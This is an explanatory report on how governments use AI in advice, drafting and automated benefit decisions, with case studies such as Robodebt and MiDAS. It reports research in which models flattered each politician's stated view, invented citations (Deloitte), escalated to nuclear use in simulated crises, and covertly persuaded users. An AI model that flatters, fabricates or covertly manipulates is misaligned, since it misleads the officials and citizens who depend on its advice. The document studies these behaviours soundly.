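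The ban has become harder to keep. By early June 2026 members had asked over 41,000 parliamentary questions that year, about 41% more than the 29,000 asked in the same period of 2025. Burne (2026), in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*, linked the rise to AI, though the totals alone can't show how much of it AI caused. If members can produce questions in seconds and officials have to answer each one by hand, departments will have to hire more staff, accept longer delays or relax the ban.

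Ministers are also hearing arguments for using AI more widely. In November the government drew up a paper for a cabinet committee arguing that AI should prompt a rethink of how government operates and should improve services and waiting times, according to *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (The Irish Times, 2026).

Irish politicians have also struggled to distinguish help from authorship in their own work. In June, members of the European Parliament from Fianna Fáil, one of Ireland's governing parties, proposed guidelines to restrict AI in speeches and policy. Barry Andrews wrote the draft with the help of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026).

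### Drafting laws and regulations

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension" bill and was astonished by how much it offered, down to specific wording. He did not name the tool, and his remark does not show that any of its wording went into the bill.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had a more systematic plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an aviation rule that was not yet public. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter suggested that Gemini could do most of the drafting. The department's top lawyer wanted rules quickly and was content for them to be good enough.

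An American federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasons are inadequate. Airlines, unions and safety groups may catch a mistake that the drafters missed. But commenters start from the published text, and they may never learn of an option that the AI failed to suggest. They will also have more rules to read if agencies can draft them much faster. Outsiders usually can't check a minister's briefing at all, because the government keeps it confidential.

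### AI with a seat in government

#### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. It was to support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice.

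The announcement did not explain who would write the system's questions, whether ministers would receive its analysis before they decided, or whether they would have to respond to it. These details matter more than the title, because a system that comments on decisions after ministers have made them is closer to an auditor than an adviser.

In April 2026 the UAE government set a target for AI agents to carry out work and make decisions in 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years. It will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In June it merged three bodies into an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the cabinet and will run AI data platforms to support government decisions, according to the same office's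 *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

These plans show very little about what the system does in cabinet. The government announced the April target at a cabinet meeting held after the system was due to take its seat. Its statement on the meeting covers dozens of matters, including aviation fuel and rhinoceros protection, but does not mention any advice from the system. This is only weak evidence that the system gave none, since governments rarely publish who advised what. Minutes or the system's own papers would be needed to show whether ministers consult it and how often they follow its advice.

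The 50% target will also be hard to interpret, because an agency might count a whole service as transformed when an AI agent handles only one step of it. Ministers whose assessment depends on fast adoption have a reason to count these partly changed services. They also have little reason to keep an older procedure running as a fallback.

#### Albania

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella to handle public procurement. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, with the face of an Albanian actress. The government kept the face for the new role. The actress says she never consented to this use of her likeness and is suing over it, according to AlgorithmWatch.

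There is therefore better evidence that Diella serves the public on the portal than that it plays any part in awarding contracts. Evidence of a part in awarding contracts would be a list of tenders with the system's assessment of each and a record of whether officials followed it. The title of minister is not such evidence, and a person still has to answer for the contracts.

### Why the extent of use is hard to establish

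Governments and outsiders can disagree about what counts as official use of AI. AlgorithmWatch asked the German government for prompts that the chancellor and two ministers had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in that role. This could be consistent with his account of using chatbots for one to two hours a day if he and his ministry treat them as a private aid to thinking. But his thinking about digital policy affects what his ministry does. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery missed its deadline.

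In Britain, the release of Kyle's seven questions did not lead to routine disclosure. Requests for longer lists of prompts were refused as "vexatious". In October 2025 the party Die Linke asked in the German parliament about AI in the federal government, and ministers mostly referred it to material they had already published. Public registers name the tools that departments have built or bought, but not which briefings contain AI text.

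AI use on private devices and accounts is harder still to trace. The public learned about the Downing Street aide because a fellow passenger caught the aide on camera. A ban on AI-written answers may also lead some officials to hide their use. The British manager turned to AI on personal devices because the approved tools were poor. Irish departments can report truthfully which uses they allow without knowing how every official uses AI.

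Outsiders sometimes try to infer from a decision whether AI contributed to it. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch considers it likely that the administration took the formula from a chatbot, but concedes that this can't be proved. The formula is simple, so officials could have thought of it themselves.

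As a result, the known cases are an unrepresentative sample. Some leaders talked openly about using AI, some were caught using it, and some governments wanted publicity for a new system. Routine, unpublicized use by officials is probably much more common than these cases suggest, while the grandest titles given to AI systems may overstate what the systems do.

### From occasional use to dependence

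The cases can be graded by how far AI has become part of the way the work is done:

- In occasional use, someone consults AI now and then and nothing else changes.
- In regular use, it is a habit, but the old procedure remains.
- In built-in use, AI has its own step in the procedure.
- In dependence, much of the work would stop without AI.

| Case | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Irish answers to parliament | No permitted use | Whether all staff obey the ban |
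| Downing Street speech | Occasional | Whether aides do this often |
| Peter Kyle | Occasional | Whether the seven questions were typical |
| Ulf Kristersson | Regular | Whether the second opinions changed decisions |
| Karsten Wildberger | Regular and heavy | How much reaches his ministry's work |
| Redbox | Regular | How many messages concerned advice to ministers |
| Japanese answers to parliament | Built-in, as a prototype | How much work it saves after checking |
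| US transport rules | Built-in, as a plan | How many final rules AI has drafted |
| UAE and Albania | Unknown | Whether the systems affect decisions |

None of the cases in the table yet amounts to proven dependence on AI. Wildberger may use AI more than any other minister listed, but he could think a problem through without it or ask his officials. If the UAE meets its target, it could become more dependent than all the others, because it wants AI agents to make decisions as well as draft them.

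Japan has the clearest route to dependence, although its officials can still fall back on writing these answers themselves, as they did before the prototype arrived in October 2026. In the agency's first survey, 31% of 6,439 respondents hardly or never used Gennai, according to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026).

Suppose the prototype cuts the nightly work from seven hours to five, so that D is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. If the tool failed one evening, officials would finish at about 1:30 in the morning, as they do now, and the minister would have every answer in time. Now suppose members also start asking 41% more questions, as in Ireland. D would still be 0.29, but officials would finish at about 1:30 with the tool and about 4:20 without it. If the tool then failed, any further rise in questions, or any cut in staff, could leave the minister without some of the answers when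 the committee met.

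## How an AI adviser can shape the decision

When a language model helps to prepare a minister's papers, it can influence the decision through the facts it includes, the options it lists, its tendency to agree with the person asking, or its ability to persuade. Human advisers can influence ministers in the same ways, so a fair test of AI advice compares it with theirs. If several departments use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

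### Selecting the facts

Somebody has to decide which parts of the evidence reach the minister. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle on this step. They compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. An analyst normally labels important passages with short descriptions, called codes, and then groups the codes into themes.

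Five experts analysed the documents by hand, and their work was the benchmark for depth. A customised version of GPT-4, following a written protocol, produced 713 codes, each with a quotation that anyone could check, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes. A script that sent every document to a GPT model with fixed instructions produced 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes. A simpler statistical program, which looks for words that often occur together, produced 14 rough topics and no quotations. All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but the AI models missed important context.

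After the script had run, Turobov and Coyle cut its 57 themes to nine by writing rules for merging them. They argue that whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist. An official who asks a chatbot for the main themes leaves those rules to the model and never sees what it merged or left out.

The experts set the standard, so the study could not have shown AI reading better than they did. It also used a 2024 model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested much newer models on its own work, grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

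*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 82% by November, but that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is most of the work of writing a two-page briefing. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so it would be unwise to let one model both draft a briefing and judge it.

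A model may also give a claim more or less weight because of who made it. AlgorithmWatch asked language models to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. When the prompt attributed the argument to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, the rating was 0.78. When it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58, because the model judged the foundation unlikely to hold that view. The doubt was reasonable, since the testers had swapped the names, but it was about the source rather than the strength of the argument. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument that goes against its author's usual position.

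#### Deloitte's invented references

Sometimes the facts an AI adviser supplies do not exist. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on a computer system that automates penalties for welfare claimants. The report cited academic papers that nobody had written and quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it named. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the press. Correspondence released by the department includes a journalist's question about one of the doubtful references, a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, for which Deloitte had given page numbers.

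A new version that removed more than a dozen of the errors appeared in October, and Deloitte had to return part of its A$440,000 fee, Region reported. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, according to a later Fortune article (2025). If so, the findings never depended on those references, and the footnotes misled readers about what supported the advice.

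Rudge could catch the errors because the report was public, unlike most ministerial briefings. Invented references are also among the easiest faults to find, because anyone can look them up. Checking a briefing's references will not reveal a one-sided selection of true facts.

### Setting the options

The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that language models tend to give standard answers and seldom suggest radical ones unless the user pushes for them. A model's draft may also put some political principles above others without anyone having decided this. Suppose a minister wants to cut hospital waiting times. If the draft is written to treat as many patients as possible, it will favour big city hospitals and may leave out an option that protects small rural ones. The minister might have preferred that option, but would have to know it was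 missing to ask for it.

Two sets of tests by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI show how much the options offered to a model can affect its own choices. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put 400 foreign-policy scenarios to seven models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose force when the only options were force and no force. When threatening force was added as a third option, it mostly chose that instead.

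The second set covered nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight newer models 151 scenarios, in many versions, and asked each question five times. On arms control questions, the models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the refusals in the main test may therefore have occurred because the models had no option to propose conditions.

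In these tests, models chose from options written by people. In a ministry, a model may instead write the options that the minister chooses from. The tests do not show whether a missing option affects ministers' choices as much as it affects models' choices.

A model can also remove an option in practice by never recommending it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions involved a concession, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing.

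Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

Payne's models were playing to win, which may have made them stubborn. In the nuclear benchmark, where models advised a state on a single decision, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in at most 2% of its responses on escalation. They recommended either using or threatening to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each of Payne's games contained many decisions. But GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and its restraint as an adviser would have been a poor predictor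 of how it behaved as a leader facing a deadline.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

Researchers call a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to want sycophancy. AlgorithmWatch tested for it with a prompt like one a policy analyst might write, containing two invented emails about regulating AI. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, who is centre-right. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's reply to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to Merz's was that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. Both replies gave "medium" as the level of confidence.

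Each email also stated the office's opinion, and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the politician's name from that of the stated opinion. AlgorithmWatch ran only small-scale tests, and in other cases a similar change made no difference or the model's answer included a note that the prompt requested support for a particular view. Still, the example shows that asking for an evidence-based answer does not always produce one. If a leader asks a chatbot for a second opinion, as Sweden's prime minister does, and the wording reveals the opinion already held, the chatbot may repeat it.

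Alarming language can have a similar effect. In some versions of the nuclear scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. DeepSeek's model then recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 8.3 percentage points more often. The rate also rose by about four points for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. An official who is already frightened may describe a crisis in alarming terms and get more forceful advice as a result.

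Which country the models advised made a bigger difference. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This gap may be sensible, because countries have different weapons and doctrines, but it also means a test run for one government may not predict the advice another would get.

AlgorithmWatch recommends asking a chatbot the same question in several ways. For example, an official could ask about a policy once as a supporter and once as an opponent, then look for conclusions that appear in both answers.

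### Persuading

A model may also persuade a minister by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though they had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

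AI also beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Slowing it down cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The effect faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation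 to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that covert persuasion had a far smaller effect. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted in naturally. This shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

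The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, and 40% of its users never saw basic income mentioned. That does not fully explain its weaker effect, because users whose conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

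Neither study involved ministers. Ministers deal with policy questions all day, so a chatbot would have many more chances to influence them than it had with Velez and colleagues' voters. But ministers also hear the other side from officials, colleagues and lobbyists, and may have promised in public not to change their minds. The traditional submission also protects them somewhat, because only so many claims fit on two pages, but a minister who talks to a chatbot directly loses that limit.

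### Repeating one model's error

Governments often guard against bad advice by asking several people. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three rely on one model and err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single adviser.

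The minister also loses disagreement as a warning sign. When a majority of three independent advisers is wrong, the remaining adviser disagrees in 27 cases out of 28. Unanimous advice is wrong only about once in 730 times if the advisers are independent, but once in ten if all three rely on the same model, and the minister sees the same agreement in both cases.

Most real advisers fall in between. If the three repeat one model's answer on half of all questions and judge the rest independently, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time. Human officials are not fully independent either, because they read the same research and talk to one another. AlgorithmWatch warns that chatbots could make this worse if officials across a government prompt them in similar ways and mistake the similar answers for a consensus.

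In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43% of the prompts on escalation, and for 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Three departments that use the same model would therefore not always make the same mistake. Asking the model repeatedly can average out random errors, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Using several suppliers helps with some questions more than others. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different patterns of answers about escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. That may well be good advice, but if the models shared a mistake, buying a second model would not reveal it.

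### The case for AI advice

A minister can load the full report behind a submission into a good chatbot and ask what the summary left out, rather than rely on the summaries of summaries that David Davis complained about. The Institute for Government thinks ministers who can learn about a subject quickly should be better at challenging officials. It also sees a risk that they will become attached to superficial talking points and make it harder for officials to give good advice.

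Speed is another benefit. The institute quotes the British government's claim that its Consult tool summarises and groups responses to public consultations a thousand times faster than human analysts. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, James Ancell, head of foresight at a Cabinet Office analysis centre, says he uses AI to build interactive tools, such as models of tax and spending choices, often in less than a day. A minister with such a tool could change an assumption during a meeting and see the result, instead of waiting for another paper. Ancell admits he does not always fully understand the code, and points out that faster drafting will not give ministers more time to read.

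Officials could use the time AI saves them to improve their advice. The Institute for Government suggests that they spend more time with front-line staff, learning what nobody has written down, such as how hospitals get round a target. AI may also help people with opposing views to find common ground. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) cites experiments with over 5,000 participants in which an AI system was better than human mediators at drafting statements that a group could share, while still including the minority's criticisms.

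Human advisers make mistakes and have biases. An official may defend the department's budget or tell a minister what the minister wants to hear. The Institute for Government compares checking a model's work with checking another official's. If a model were wrong less than 2.8% of the time, relying on it alone would be safer than following a majority of the three independent advisers in the example, even with the danger of shared errors.

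Few of the studies can show whether AI gives better advice than people do, and none compares the advice a minister gets from a model with advice from an official.

| Study | What it tested | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Turobov and Coyle | Finding themes in UN documents | Five experts, who set the standard |
| Hong | Epoch AI's own work | The standard for its employees |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Open persuasion | Laypeople, debaters and canvassers |
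| Velez and colleagues | Covert and open persuasion | None |
| AlgorithmWatch | Prompts like those of officials | None |
| Jensen and colleagues (2025) | Foreign-policy choices | None |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Nuclear-policy choices | None |
| Payne | Simulated nuclear crises | None |

Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Because of its age, the experiment is weak evidence about the models that governments can use now.

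AI advice is also easier to test for bias than human advice. AlgorithmWatch could change a politician's name and ask again, and Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers to their nuclear questions. A senior official can't be expected to give a fresh answer each time to the same question asked five times, for five different ministers. A government could run such tests on every new version of a chatbot before its staff start using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could also repeat a fixed set of prompts and check whether the answers become more political.

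## What happened when agencies automated decisions about people

Government agencies have used computers to decide benefit and tax cases for decades. Some of these systems failed badly enough for inquiries, courts and auditors to investigate, so there is much better evidence about them than about AI advice to ministers. They followed rules written by programmers, along with a statistical risk score in the Netherlands, and none of them was a language model.

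Automated systems can gather facts, guide an official through the law, recommend an outcome or make the decision, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry. The Dutch score was used to choose cases for officials to examine. For a time, the systems in Australia and Michigan issued debts or fraud findings when two records didn't match, without an official looking at the case.

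### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held the total that each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two figures. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes.

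Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $150. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She has no earnings while on benefit, so she correctly receives $500 each time. Her employer reports $19,500 for the year, which averages $750 a fortnight. With earnings of $750, her entitlement would be:

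500 − 0.5 × (750 − 150) = $200

The department would therefore claim that it had overpaid her by $300 in each of 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill would be $4,290, though she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission on the scheme, reported in Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, only about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year.

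Before Robodebt, officials sometimes used averages, but they also contacted recipients, read their files and asked employers for information. They raised about 20,000 debts a year this way. Robodebt raised 20,000 a week (Carney 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). By the earlier formula, D was 1 − 1/52, or 0.98, even if all the old staff had stayed. At their old pace, they would have needed about 40 years to check the 794,000 false debts that the scheme eventually raised. The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

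The department later brought officials back into the process, but told them to accept the averaged earnings. Deanna Amato earned $24,811 from a café in the year to June 2012 and became eligible for a student benefit only in March 2012. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that the department wrote to an address she had left in 2014. In February 2018 an official rang her twice, left messages, and decided to use the averaged figure 53 minutes after the second call. The instructions barred officials from relying on the earnings she had reported at the time unless they could verify them in a conversation with her. In September 2018 the department took money from her tax refund.

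Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The royal commission found that a pilot had indicated that debts would probably be inaccurate in 60% of planned cases, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Staff complained that they could not check the results against evidence already on file. Ministers instead heard about record numbers of reviews and large savings.

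Outside checks failed too. In 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, after officials had withheld important information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Some recipients won at a tribunal, and the government did not appeal, which kept those rulings out of public view. Carney calculates that only one false debt in 2,000 reached external review.

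Amato's test case forced the Australian government to admit in 2019 that Robodebt debts based only on income averaging were unlawful. By then the scheme had wrongly pursued 526,000 people. The royal commission knew of a number of them who had died by suicide. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million in compensation, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

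### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to process unemployment claims and look for fraud. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' wage records. In the lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that people had ten days to answer an online questionnaire, and that MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud. They also alleged that it spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. The penalty was four times the sum in dispute, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

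Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. It then reviewed all the fraud penalties from that period that had not been appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that a computer decided alone and cases that an investigator also handled.

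| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The table does not prove that investigators halved the errors, since they may have received different kinds of case. Sending a case to a person was not enough to prevent errors, because 44% of those findings were still wrong.

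The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Comparing two wage records can show an overpayment but not intent, so MiDAS could have identified overpayments correctly while wrongly classifying them as fraud.

Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the combined total. The people in the other 93% of cases had not appealed, though most turned out to have good grounds to. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of complaints would have greatly underestimated its errors.

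Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal records suggested that moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe might also have introduced errors, but officials refused to confirm or deny it. The state kept MiDAS and required a person to verify fraud findings. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017), and began refunding $20.8 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

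### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a benefit that covers part of the cost. The tax office pays the benefit in advance and checks later whether the family was entitled to it. From 2013 it used a statistical model, trained on past applications, to score each application by how likely it was to contain errors. Officials examined those with the highest scores.

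The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model's use of Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators was discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether there was a good reason to suspect the family.

The score determined whom officials checked, but the way they applied the law did the worst financial damage. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered 90%, or €10,800, the parents had to pay €1,200. If they could prove only €700 of that, they might have to repay all €10,800. A proportional rule would have covered 90% of the €11,500 they could account for, or €10,350, and reclaimed €450.

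The tax office also denied ordinary repayment plans to many parents it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families who had used the same childminding agency. A legal adviser inside the tax office recommended compensation that year, but managers did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Maarten Bouwmeester, whose research Carney cites, attributes such failures partly to complicated appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid.

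A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000. About 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many of the cases came from investigations of childminding agencies or predated the model, so the risk score can't explain the whole scandal.

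### Pre-filled tax returns in Denmark

Denmark has sent taxpayers pre-filled returns since 1988. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person, and the tax authority works out the tax. Taxpayers see the result online in March and are taken to accept it unless they correct it by 1 May.

Robodebt also took employers' figures and treated silence as agreement. An annual total is the right number for income tax, which depends mainly on a person's income for the year, but Robodebt used one to estimate income in individual fortnights. Danish taxpayers can also compare the return with recent payslips, whereas Australians had to find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old. If a deduction is missing in Denmark, the person usually pays too much tax until they correct it, rather than facing an accusation of fraud.

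In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment they ran with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others had reported, but a good deal on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Pre-filling tax returns therefore works best for employees with simple finances, and less well for the self-employed.

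The same tax authority failed when it automated a harder task. Its debt collection system, EFI, had to collect debts owed to many public bodies under many different rules. The government shut EFI down in 2015 after lawyers found that it could not ensure debts were collected lawfully.

### Separating the causes

Bad law or policy did the most damage in Australia and the Netherlands. Robodebt would have produced false debts even if the tax data and software had been perfect. A fairer repayment rule would have spared Dutch parents from ruin, even if the model had still picked them unfairly. In Michigan, legislators had restricted eligibility two years before MiDAS began. The share of unemployed people who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, a drop that Steve Gray, who later directed the agency, said was "baked into the system", according to Bridge Michigan.

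Agencies can also apply an unlawful rule for decades without a scheme like Robodebt. Australian officials used a related method, income apportionment, to divide earnings between benefit fortnights when work dates did not match those fortnights. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* works through a hypothetical case in which this would have created a debt of $62.70. The practice dates to at least 1991 and may have affected 5.3 million debts, but officials could not establish when or why it began. Automation did not create that mistake, but Robodebt's speed allowed a comparable one to reach hundreds of thousands of people within four years.

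Bad data played a smaller part. Robodebt sometimes counted the same job twice because an employer appeared under different names, and MiDAS may have inherited faulty records. Better data would have prevented those errors but not the averaging.

Cutting staff out of the process removed the people most likely to notice the problem. Australian officials did notice it, but they lacked the authority to correct a result and enough colleagues to check thousands of cases a week. Those limits were a bigger problem there than the loss of skill. In Michigan, investigators may have upheld so many findings partly because they deferred to the computer, but the published figures can't separate that effect from poor training or a bad penalty policy.

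Dependence can make a known error expensive to fix. British courts found fault with how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, handled pay that arrived on irregular dates. According to Carney, the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

### Which causes carry over to language models

There is still little public evidence of language models or AI agents making final decisions on benefit, tax or immigration claims. Most known uses help officials with part of the work. In 2025 the British Home Office published an evaluation of trials in which officials still decided asylum claims, but one tool summarised interviews for them and another searched policy documents. The summaries saved officials 23 minutes per case, but 9% were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the evaluators removed those from the trial.

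A bad policy would do just as much harm if a language model applied it. Australia's government lawyers noticed that the plan conflicted with the law, but their superiors did not act on the advice. A model might also detect such a conflict, but its warning would be as easy to leave out of a cabinet paper as the lawyers' was.

Language models could reduce some data problems. Robodebt's rules could not take account of a letter explaining that someone had stopped work to study. A language model could read the letter, compare it with old payslips and draft a sensible follow-up question. It could also misread them or invent a fact, which Robodebt's simple averaging could not do. Because a language model can handle messy cases that older software had to leave to people, an agency could also cut far more of its experienced staff.

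An AI's errors may also be harder to trace. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that it took Senate hearings, court cases and a royal commission to work out how Robodebt operated, and that people may never learn the precise reasoning behind an AI's decision. Once investigators understood Robodebt's averaging rule, though, the government could look for all the debts that relied on it and cancel them together. A language model might make different mistakes in different cases, so finding one would not identify the rest.

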